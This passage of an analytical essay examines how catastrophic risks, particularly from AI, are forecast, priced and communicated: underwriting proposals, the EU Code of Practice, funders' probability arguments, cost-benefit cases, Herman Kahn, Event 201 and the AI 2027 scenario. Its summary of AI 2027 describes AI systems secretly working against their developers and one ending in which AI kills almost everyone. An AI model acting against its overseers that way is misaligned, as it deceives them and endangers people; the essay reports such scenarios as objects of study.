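Insurance practice supports the proposal much better for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities. An insurer can look up what it has insured in the centre of Atlanta, but has no similar record showing how often an AI system will bring down a continent's power supply. Insurers therefore face the same reference-class problem as other forecasters. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the Treasury asks mainly for losses. They also cite a review of cyber insurance, a field they consider close to AI, which found that insurers reduce errors in their models by consulting experts and checking claims. However, insurers have no claims to check for a catastrophe that has never happened.

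Underwriters have a stronger incentive than most forecasters to estimate risk accurately, because their company loses money if it sells cover too cheaply. The proposed underwriters would lack this incentive, since they would only have to write down an estimate, and nobody might ever find out whether it was right. Selling cover would not help much with the largest disasters either, because an insurer that expects to go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little reason to care whether its price was too low by a factor of two or twenty.

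The stories' detail also makes them hard to price. A story set at a particular street corner and hour has almost no chance of coming true exactly. If underwriters price only that exact story, it adds almost nothing to the total, and even a thousand such stories might not add up to the real risk. If they price every event that resembles it, someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details matter for estimating an event's cost and frequency, but leave the question open. The choice of details also affects the total, because overlapping events would be counted twice. In the example above, a national grid failure that grows into the continental breakdown must be counted in only one row.

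### How long the list should be

The agency also has to decide when to stop writing stories. Carpenter and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the best policy is to continue as long as the expected benefit of another story exceeds the cost of writing it and estimating its likelihood and loss. This is hard to apply because the benefit depends on a catastrophe that nobody has yet imagined. If the agency learns less from each new story about a power failure, it should eventually stop writing them. But new technology may keep creating kinds of catastrophe that the agency has not yet considered.

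The model therefore does not show that the list is complete, and whatever is missing remains a quantity outside the analysis. Carpenter and colleagues expect writers to favour dramatic events, subjects they know well and stories like those they have already told. They recommend varied teams and audits of how the teams choose their subjects. They also warn that analysts who speculate systematically may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed.

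Comparing lists from two teams would give some idea of how many scenarios are missing. Suppose each team wrote 20 scenarios without consulting the other, and 10 appeared on both lists. Each team would have found half of the other's scenarios, which suggests that there are about 40 in all. The two lists together contain 30, so both teams would have missed about 10. Even a low estimate like this is informative, though the true number is probably higher because people with similar training tend to miss the same things.

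Publishing the list is also risky, because criminals could learn from the stories and an AI system with goals its developers did not intend might choose harmful actions that nobody had written about. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private for this reason. Outsiders would then find it harder to correct the estimates or notice a gap, so secrecy makes most sense for stories that would give an attacker new information.

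### Scenarios in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places a related demand on developers of the most capable AI models, who must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from such models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

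The *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose text appears on the Future of Life Institute's site, requires a company to identify the systemic risks from its model, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. At a minimum, it must complete this process before it puts the model on the market.

The company writes scenarios for each risk it has identified, builds a model of the risk from them, and then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Other industries usually follow the same order. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and places scenario analysis among the ways to identify risks, ahead of methods for estimating their likelihood.

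The Code is less strict about the numbers. A company may express its estimate as a probability, in words such as "unlikely", or as a position on a grid of likelihood and impact. It can therefore comply by using the kind of grid that Cox found could rank dangers in the wrong order.

The Code also lacks the separation that Carpenter and colleagues want, because the same company writes the scenarios and estimates their probability. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to find its own scenarios improbable, so the likely bias here is towards estimates that are too low rather than too high. A sceptical underwriter would need to ask about this bias. But the company reports to the Commission's AI Office, which must protect confidential information, so outsiders may never see enough to question the estimates.

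Officials at the AI Office could take on the sceptic's role. But in a statement published with the chapter, the experts who had led its drafting warned that nobody at the office was responsible for following frontier AI developments and thinking through what they meant. They recommended a foresight unit, which could also check whether companies' scenarios had left out anything important.

Companies define tiers of risk for their models, and the Code explicitly requires them to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, not whether a catastrophe will follow, so officials can check them within a few years. A company that repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it expected would have a poor case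 for delaying the next tier's safeguards.

It is too early to judge how well companies apply the scenario measures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, examine models and order recalls were not to begin until 2 August 2026. The companies that signed the Code have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which the European Commission says will help them apply the Code consistently. The most informative evidence would be a case of a company changing a safeguard or postponing a release because of a scenario.

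## What funders have been told

Researchers seeking money to study or prevent an unprecedented disaster would compare precautions and make no forecasts if they relied on the prioritisation argument alone. Some have come close by asking only for enough money to find out whether a danger is serious. But most influential appeals depend on a probability, even if a reader has to search for it.

### A millionth of a percentage point

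Nick Bostrom made one of the most ambitious appeals in a 2013 paper on existential risk. He supposed that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and could support a billion people at a time. If each person lived for a century, there would be room for 10¹⁶ future lives:

(10⁹ years × 10⁹ people) ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives

An action that lowered the chance of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives in expectation:

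10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement. If he is right, tiny reductions in existential risk are worth more than almost anything else a donor could fund.

This ranking is based on harm and does not include the current level of risk. A funder still needs a reason to believe that an action lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸, a change far too small to measure. The calculation also assumes that humanity, if it avoids a catastrophe now, will survive for about a billion years.

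Many people who argue from the size of the stakes also believe existential risk is high. Toby Ord, for example, puts it at one in six by 2100. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that if the risk stays high, humanity will probably not last long, so there is much less future to save.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries in all, counting this one. The table gives the value of reducing this century's risk, in centuries of human life.

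| Risk in each century | Expected centuries for survivors | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Value of cutting it by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth the same as cutting a 2 per cent risk by a tenth. The first cut adds two percentage points to the chance of enjoying five centuries, and the second adds 0.2 points to the chance of enjoying fifty. But a cut of one percentage point is worth a tenth as much at the higher risk as at the lower.

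The effect on Bostrom's figure is dramatic. A century with a billion people in it contains a billion lives, so at a risk of 20 per cent a century his tiny reduction would save 50 lives instead of 100 million:

10⁻⁸ × 5 × 10⁹ = 50 lives

Thorstad tries several ways to justify the larger number. If later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, reducing the risk becomes more valuable, but that value also falls faster as the risk rises. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every century, not just this one, would still be worth only about 0.56 times as much as one century.

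The most promising defence of the argument from stakes is the "time of perils", an idea often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan that the risk is high while people learn to handle dangerous technology, and then falls to a very low level. Thorstad thinks the evidence for it is poor. The risk would also have to fall to about 1 in 10 million per century for survivors to expect ten million centuries, the number needed to get back to 100 million lives. The argument therefore still depends on a forecast, and about a much more distant future than any that the experts and superforecasters tried to predict.

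Precautions still have value. A tenth of a century of human life is ten years for everyone alive, far more than most charities could provide.

### Three tests for a cause

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed more than $5 billion in grants since 2014. It compares causes by three tests: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little others already spend on it) and tractability (how much progress extra money would bring). In the formula for the value of a precaution, importance combines *p* and *H*, and the other two tests help a funder guess what *r* it can get for a given *c*.

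Berger (2014) wrote *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* when the organisation was choosing its first catastrophic-risk causes. Berger rated catastrophic risks high on importance and neglectedness but low on tractability, because a donor "would likely struggle to know whether they were making a difference", and tentatively concluded that the strengths outweighed the weakness.

He used probabilities to choose among the dangers. If humanity had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting 300,000 years, so the risk from nature is probably lower than that. He estimated a chance of around 1 in 100,000 that an untracked asteroid would cause a global catastrophe over the next century. This reasoning from past survival does not apply to engineered pathogens or advanced AI, because they are too new. His three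 leading candidates were biosecurity, research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, and AI. For these, he gave the risk of extreme harm as "potentially reasonably high (1%+)" over 50 to 100 years.

The "1%+" figure is a loose forecast, and it mattered less than it seems to. Berger put the chance of a volcanic eruption large enough to cause major crop failures at below 1 per cent over a century, which could be only slightly lower. Volcanoes rated poorly largely because nobody could predict or prevent an eruption.

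The case for AI rested instead on the value of learning more. Most AI researchers were not worried about powerful autonomous systems, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. But he had seen no rigorous public assessment that supported their lack of concern, and thought an assessment would be worth funding even if it concluded that they were right. His colleague Holden Karnofsky was keener, and wanted to know whether so few people were preparing because they had good reason to be confident or because they had neglected the question. The case for learning more holds if there is even a modest chance that the answer would change how a funder spends its money. Of the appeals made to funders, it fits the prioritisation argument best.

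It can justify a study, but not a large programme that continues for years. Coefficient Giving now has such a programme. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, out of more than $1 billion for all causes. Berger, now the chief executive, writes that people who expected human-level AI soon have made much more accurate predictions than he did. He also notes that extrapolating from recent trends, as he now does, can drive financial bubbles. Faster progress than he expected is good evidence that powerful AI could arrive early, but much weaker evidence about how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe.

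The public case for the programme no longer includes a number. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, the page for its AI fund, refers to a "strong possibility" that AI will soon outperform people at nearly all mental work, and adds that many experts think the risks could endanger civilisation. A donor cannot tell from this whether Coefficient Giving puts the risk at 1 per cent or 20.

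Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) explains that the organisation now gives significantly more weight to importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less to tractability, because a problem that looks hopeless in the second year may become manageable by the fifth. Its campaign for more housing in American cities is an example. Researchers can estimate the importance of lead poisoning from existing harm, since it kills more than 1.5 million people a year, but the importance of a catastrophe that has never happened depends on *p*. For such catastrophes, the change therefore gives more weight to *p*, the least certain number in the calculation.

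### Grants that will probably fail

In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* explains the reasoning with two imaginary grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so the organisation regards them as equally promising.

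Its examples of success include the research behind the Green Revolution, which it credits with saving about a billion people from starvation, and the contraceptive pill. In both cases people could see whether the gamble had succeeded. A donor who funds work to prevent a catastrophe may never learn whether the work succeeded or whether the disaster would have happened without it. Sometimes a failure is visible earlier. After Covid-19, Coefficient Giving funded advocacy on pandemic preparedness, but governments never authorised most of the proposed spending.

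The organisation admits that it cannot calculate expected values precisely, and suspects that its models are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. Staff often imagine the best and worst plausible results of a grant instead of assigning a probability to every outcome. They also forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track those forecasts. Using scenarios alongside forecasts is sensible, but the record will mostly show how well staff predict what grantees do rather than how well they judge the danger.

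The calculations for global health are more exact. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* sets a minimum return roughly equal to a year of healthy life for every $50. A team that wanted $350,000 to develop a portable scanner for lead in paint easily met this minimum, with an expected 23,000 healthy years. The page contains no such calculation for a catastrophe, but a reader can make a rough one. At $50 per healthy year, the $157 million for technical AI safety would have to save about 3 million healthy years. If the world's 8 billion people have an average of 40 healthy years left, extinction would eliminate 320 billion healthy years. The grants would therefore meet the minimum if they lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 100,000.

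The reduction required depends on the size of the risk. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, the grants have to remove a ten-thousandth of that risk. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, they have to remove about a four-hundredth. Both may be achievable, but nobody can check, and the estimate of *r* is at least as speculative as that of *p*.

### Prizes for changing a forecast

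The Future Fund, a charity funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was much more open about its forecasts. In September 2022 it published its probabilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can, and offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved one of those probabilities past a stated threshold.

| Claim | Fund's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
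|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The fund offered $1.5 million for moving the first figure, or the one for 2043, below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent, and $200,000 for significant original analysis.

If the 15 per cent also applies to AGI that arrives by 2043, the fund's estimates imply a 3 per cent chance that AGI would arrive by then and cause an existential catastrophe. The chance would be 0.7 per cent at the two lower thresholds and about 16 per cent at the two upper ones. A funder could reasonably spend very different amounts at these levels of risk, so paying for better arguments made sense. The offer was also fair in one respect, because a writer could win by arguing that the danger was smaller than the fund thought.

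However, as in the tournament on extinction, the prizes could reward persuasive arguments but not accurate forecasts. The 15 per cent figure also lacked a clear baseline, because entrants had to guess how much safety work would be done, including work the fund itself might pay for.

FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the contest ended with it. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked entrants for the probability of AGI by 2043 and of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, two of the Future Fund's questions. The new contest received 135 entries, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). One of the top prizes went to an essay arguing from the behaviour of financial markets that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. In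 the comments on the announcement, a staff member explained that the judges had looked for the best challenges to their views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. But he did not think the entries had changed the judges' views much. The judges may have already considered the best objections, or they may have been hard to persuade.

### The bill for an ordinary government

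In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley want an argument that democratic governments could use. They think voters would reject a policy based on the astronomical value of future lives, because it could demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk. They therefore count only present-day benefits, and ask what the United States would pay to avoid a catastrophe if it used the methods its agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

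They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Their programme includes vaccines and protective equipment, a network for detecting new pathogens in waste water, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. The table follows their most cautious calculation.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Risk over a century from AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%) | 17% |
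| Equivalent risk over a decade | 1.85% |
| Reduction in the decade's risk from the programme | 0.1 percentage points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if the benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $646 billion |
| Cost of the programme | Less than $400 billion |

Shulman and Thornley consider some of these inputs too pessimistic. If the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive. This argument does not depend on a long future, so Thorstad's objection does not affect it.

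The 17 per cent comes from Ord's estimates, which are largely personal judgements. But neither it nor the 1.85 per cent enters the final multiplication, which starts from the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. The level of risk still affects how large a reduction is believable. If the 1.85 per cent were ten times lower, a cut of 0.1 points would remove more than half the risk, so it is more realistic to assume that the programme would remove the same proportion as before.

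| Inputs | Benefit at the assumed risk | Benefit if the risk is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | $646 billion | $65 billion |
| More favourable | $8.05 trillion | $805 billion |

At a cost of $400 billion, the programme now costs far more than it returns with the cautious inputs, but still returns twice its cost with the favourable ones. The break-even risk is about 1.15 per cent a decade with the cautious inputs and 0.09 per cent with the favourable ones. Expert estimates differ so widely that a tenfold error is quite possible. The claim that cost-benefit analysis "comfortably" supports the programme is therefore too strong for the cautious case, though in the favourable case the benefits would still exceed the cost even if the risk had been greatly overestimated.

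The weakest input is the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley suggest that, across many worlds like this one, the programme would prevent a catastrophe within the decade in at least 1 in 1,000. They explain what this number means but offer little evidence for it. Pricing the programme as a whole also hides large differences between its parts. With the cautious inputs, the AI work, which accounts for up to $10 billion, would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. The waste-water network would cost $122 billion and need a cut of about 1 in 5,300, so a government could reasonably fund one without the other.

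Shulman and Thornley give a better argument for the pandemic measures in a footnote. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. Pandemics this bad have struck about once a century, or 1 per cent a year, so the measures would have to prevent about a fifth of them. As Shulman and Thornley point out, this argument does not require forecasting anything unprecedented. But the benefit only slightly exceeds the cost, and the estimated rate rests on one case in a century. If the true rate were one in 400 years, there would still be a 22 per cent chance of at least one such pandemic in a century, and the measures would have to prevent about three quarters of these pandemics to be worth their cost.

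Shulman and Thornley's argument is mainly a forecast, which they use to work out a budget. Their only comparison with other ways of saving lives is the standard price of a life. That comparison is useful to a government, because a programme that costs less per life saved than road safety deserves money before road safety.

### An assessment required by law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 began as a US Senate bill. Shulman and Thornley say the bill would make the president set up a committee of government agencies and send Congress a detailed assessment of the risks, with expert estimates and recommendations. The Act became law that December as part of the annual defence bill. In the final text, Congress asks for separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences where these are feasible and credible.

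The law supports learning more, since it funds an assessment rather than any particular precaution. But the legislators evidently did not think descriptions of the threats would be enough.

The RAND Corporation published the assessment in October 2024 for the Department of Homeland Security. It covered six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND could give rough frequencies for natural hazards with a physical record, such as asteroid impacts, but it gave no single probability of an AI catastrophe. It judged that the overall risk was growing, mainly because of the dangers that human activity contributes to.

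This was an honest answer to a difficult request, but it limits how Congress can use the assessment, because knowing whether a risk is rising or falling is not enough to rank it against others. A risk can double and still be much smaller than one that has stayed the same. For AI, legislators would have to make the missing comparison themselves, perhaps by working out a break-even probability.

### Who gains from alarm

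Researchers whose salaries depend on grants for studying a disaster have a reason to make it sound likely. The people who enter such a field may also have been the most worried to begin with, so their estimates could be too high even if none of them cares about money. Funders have a similar problem. After a decade of grants for AI safety, Coefficient Giving would find it awkward to conclude that the danger had been small all along.

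Few people compare global catastrophic risks. In 2014 Berger acknowledged that most of those he could find were connected to the effective altruist community, with which his organisation had strong ties. He named two people whose conversations with the organisation were public. One was Carl Shulman, who later wrote the case for government spending with Thornley. This is not improper, since few others had studied the subject. But a government that hears the same conclusion from a funder, its advisers and its grantees should not count it as three independent opinions.

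A claim is not false just because the people making it benefit from it, and some of the conduct here went against self-interest. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the tournament in which superforecasters put the risk from AI far below the experts' estimate, and it called the results the best recent challenge to its own view. Its critics also have interests. Companies that sell AI benefit if regulators think the risk is small, charities that fight malaria compete for some of the same donors, and academics can build a reputation through scepticism as easily as through alarm.

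Disclosure helps readers allow for these interests, but it is uneven. When Open Philanthropy announced the $75,000 prize, it added that it had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute. In his 2026 letter, Berger praises MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that his organisation has funded since 2019, and mentions in a side note that his wife works there. Each disclosure is useful but covers a single relationship. An official who reads an estimate of extinction risk usually cannot see who pays the forecaster, or whether a lower estimate would make the forecaster's next grant harder to get.

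## What the public has been told

Funders can ask researchers to explain their reasoning before paying for anything, but most of the public sees only the scenario or a headline about it. Researchers have therefore had to defend their scenarios to people who saw them as immoral, as part of a plot, or as predictions of what would happen by a certain date.

### Herman Kahn and the unthinkable

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. He based it on twelve hours of lectures at Princeton about how a nuclear war might start, unfold and end. According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), the book sold 30,000 copies and caused a sensation. Some critics disputed Kahn's strategy, but many asked whether anyone should have written such a book.

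In 1962 he answered them in *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, an extract from its opening pages, lists three objections:

1. Nobody should think about nuclear war in a detailed and rational way.
2. If anyone does, it should be the military, or at least the government, working in secret.
3. If people outside the government do it, they should not tell the public what they find.

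Kahn replied to the first objection that the bombs already existed, and that a country that kept them had to understand the risks. He compared his critics to respectable Victorians, whose refusal to discuss forced prostitution had helped it continue. He accepted that it is often better not to think about an evil if thinking will not reduce it. But he believed that leaders who understood how a nuclear war could start would be better able to avoid one.

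Others thought analysis was useless because leaders in a nuclear crisis would be irrational. Kahn answered that engineers can use rational methods to design a safe asylum, as long as they allow for the inmates' irrationality.

Many readers also found Kahn's tone callous, or suspected that a man who studied war must enjoy it. In reply, he compared himself to a surgeon. He argued that nobody shows a surgeon pictures of the patient's children during an operation, and that a surgical textbook does not caption an illustration "A particularly deplorable tumor". Even a surgeon who was secretly a sadist, he added, could do useful work. The comparison is a good defence of his tone but a weaker one of his expertise, because surgeons can point to patients who survived, whereas no strategist had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

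Kahn answered the demand for secrecy by arguing that citizens in a democracy directly or indirectly decide policy, so they should know what they are deciding. He added that people outside the government might have ideas that officials had missed. One critic gave him the example of a parent in a burning house who can save only one of two children, and said the parent would gain nothing by agonising over the choice beforehand, least of all in front of the children. Kahn replied that a country's options in a crisis depend heavily on what it has prepared. He accepted that some details of weapons had to stay secret, but thought that people could debate most of the important questions without them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask governments to justify AI policy with reasons that the public can examine.

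A more serious criticism is that leaders who have a plan for surviving a nuclear war may be more willing to risk one. Kahn mentions the charge that his kind of analysis makes planners indifferent to the future of civilisation, but his second book gave critics more specific grounds for concern. According to New Left Review's *Thinking the Unthinkable*, a hostile review, he described wars in which the two sides each destroyed one city at a time or attacked only military targets, and which might kill fewer people than the Second World War if they stopped early enough. The reviewer joked that casualties would be lower still if everyone moved to the moon first, and complained that Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions even though Western strategists now accepted his main thesis.

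This criticism matters because the formula for the value of a precaution assumes that reducing the harm leaves its probability unchanged. Suppose shelters would cut the deaths in a nuclear war from 100 million to 50 million, but would also make leaders so confident that the yearly chance of war rose from 1 to 3 per cent. Expected deaths would then rise from 1 million to 1.5 million a year. A scenario of the war could help estimate how many people the shelters would save, but not how they would affect a leader's willingness to fight.

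Kahn thought that fatalism was dangerous too, because people who believed that any war would kill everyone might neglect their defences, give in to threats or favour attacking first. Wohlstetter records that Kahn also argued that a country whose forces could survive a surprise attack would have less reason to fire early in a crisis. These arguments are reasonable, but they are claims about what makes war more or less likely, so Kahn could not defend his work by saying only that war was possible.

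He feared that without clearer thinking there would be a "cataclysm" by 2000, and perhaps as early as 1965. There has been no nuclear war since. His admirers can attribute this to clearer thinking, and his critics to luck or fear of the weapons. The absence of a disaster does not show who was right, as with the year-2000 computer repairs.

### A fictional coronavirus

On 18 October 2019, fifteen leaders from business, government and public health met in a New York hotel to respond to an imaginary pandemic. *Event 201*, the page about the exercise from its organisers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes three and a half hours of mock news broadcasts, briefings and discussion, held before an audience of nearly 130 and livestreamed to the public. The World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation were partners, and Open Philanthropy provided funding. The exercise was meant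 to teach leaders and the public where governments and companies would have to cooperate, not to test any organisation's own procedures.

In the story, a new coronavirus spread from bats to pigs to people and killed 65 million within 18 months. Three months after the exercise, the partners published seven recommendations in *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2020). They wanted larger international stockpiles of medical supplies, more capacity to manufacture vaccines quickly, plans for keeping travel and trade going, and better ways to combat misinformation before the next pandemic. The others concerned the use of companies' resources and the economic damage.

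None of this advice depended on the next pandemic being a coronavirus or killing 65 million people, so the exercise fits the prioritisation argument well in this respect. But the partners did not rank the seven measures or say what share of resources each deserved. They also relied on a forecast to explain why preparation was urgent. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote that experts agreed a pandemic was "only a matter of time", and cited an average loss from pandemics of $570 billion a year.

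By the time the recommendations appeared, a real coronavirus was spreading in China, and people began to ask whether the exercise had predicted it. The organisers replied on 24 January, in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), that they had modelled a fictional pandemic and had explicitly stated that it was not a prediction. They added that they were not now predicting 65 million deaths, because their assumptions about the fictional virus did not resemble what was known of the real one. Three days before the exercise, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019) had already called the outbreak fictional.

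Many people ignored the distinction, including some who admired the exercise. Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* presented the 65 million deaths as an expert estimate for Covid-19 that was probably far too high. The number would have been a poor forecast, since the World Health Organization's figure for excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 is less than a quarter as large. The scenario also ruled out a vaccine in the first year, but Britain began vaccinating people in December 2020.

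Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* answered people who thought the exercise had foretold the outbreak by repeating the organisers' denial that it was a prediction. Others took the timing as evidence that somebody had planned the outbreak. The denial does not address their suspicion, because a person who planned an outbreak would not need to predict it. A better answer is that such exercises are common. The same centre had already held three, and British officials had rehearsed an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2016. If somebody holds a pandemic exercise every year, every pandemic will start within a year of one. A coronavirus was also an obvious choice for the exercise after SARS and MERS.

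*The SPARS Pandemic 2025–2028*, an older scenario that the same centre published in 2017, caused similar trouble. It is also about an invented coronavirus, and is written for officials who have to communicate with the public about new drugs and vaccines during an emergency. SouthGATV mistakenly credited it as a prediction in the headline *Experts predicted a coronavirus pandemic years ago*. Conspiracy theorists took it as proof of a plot, although the scenario is described as hypothetical on page 6, as the fact-checkers at Gigafact (2021) pointed out.

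On 16 December 2021 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021) published a clarification that the scenario was a fictional narrative and "not a prediction". Science Feedback's *Johns Hopkins report 2025 SPARS pandemic isn’t evidence upcoming pandemic planned* describes an Instagram video from January 2024 whose speaker cited the scenario as evidence that "they already have the pandemic planned". By then the Covid-19 emergency had ended, but the dates in the scenario's title were still in the future, so the same story could support a claim about the next pandemic.

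### AI 2027 as a forecast

*AI 2027* is at least partly a prediction. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. In the story, AI systems at a fictional American company automate programming in early 2027 and then improve themselves until, by the end of the year, they are far better than people at every mental task. China steals one of the systems, which intensifies the race between the two countries. When staff find signs that the AI is working against them, a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company does not slow down, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AI safe with little time to spare.

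AI Futures Project wrote the scenario to start "a broad conversation" about where AI is heading and how to steer it, according to *About Us* on the scenario's website. The team invited readers to disagree, offering $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Eli Lifland, one of the main writers, gave further reasons in an interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). He said a concrete story would help people who agreed with it to prioritise their work, and would reach more readers than an abstract argument because it felt more real. The first reason is close to the prioritisation argument, but the second relies on the vividness that can lead readers to overestimate a scenario's probability.

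The writers also meant the story as a forecast. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes them saying "We predict", and Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun that the scenario was his best guess at what would happen. In a footnote in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an exchange with a critic, the team denied mixing prediction with recommendation and said it hoped the events would not happen.

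They were more confident in some parts of the story than in others. Lifland told Filan that they had tried to get the most important points right but had to fill in many details that were individually unlikely. For example, he recalled giving the AI's goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He also thought it less than 50 per cent likely that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, although several of his colleagues were close to 50. The AI Futures Project describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

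When the team began writing AI 2027 in 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, meaning he thought there was an even chance that it would exist by then. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 partly because moving the story would have taken a lot of work, and partly because they still considered it one of the most likely single years. The most likely year can still be improbable, just as the favourite in a large field of horses may have only a 20 per cent chance of winning.

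Few headlines made this distinction. Ekko Noticias' *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad* reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the story's worse ending, the AI kills almost everyone about three years after that date. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, reported that US vice-president JD Vance referred to the scenario in an interview and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a sympathetic review, recommended reading the scenario as both a forecast and speculative fiction.

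Some of this confusion was foreseeable. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected a backlash and wished the AI 2027 team had warned of it somewhere more visible than a footnote. The team later added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword. Lifland admitted to Filan that the title had helped focus attention on the date more than he and his colleagues anticipated.

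### A model that needed repair

The timeline model behind the date also had faults. One of its main inputs was the "time horizon" of AI systems, meaning the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. The modellers had to decide whether this length would keep doubling at a constant rate or double faster each time.

A small change in this assumption has a large effect. Suppose that the next doubling takes five months. If each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after:

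5 ÷ 0.10 = 50 months

If an AI's time horizon first doubles in five months and each later doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 100 months. If every doubling takes five months, it never becomes infinite. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that disagreement about this acceleration can lead to vastly different predictions. It also said it was unclear what time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough.

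The best-known critique came from titotal, the blogger who extrapolated the terrorism figures to human extinction. Lifland told Filan that titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, had found real problems, and that he had corrected the model as a result. He rejected titotal's view that this kind of exercise has little value. By December 2025 the team had replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reported that the new model's forecast for the full automation of programming was about three to five years later than the old one's.

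AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the two men's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI over this period.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

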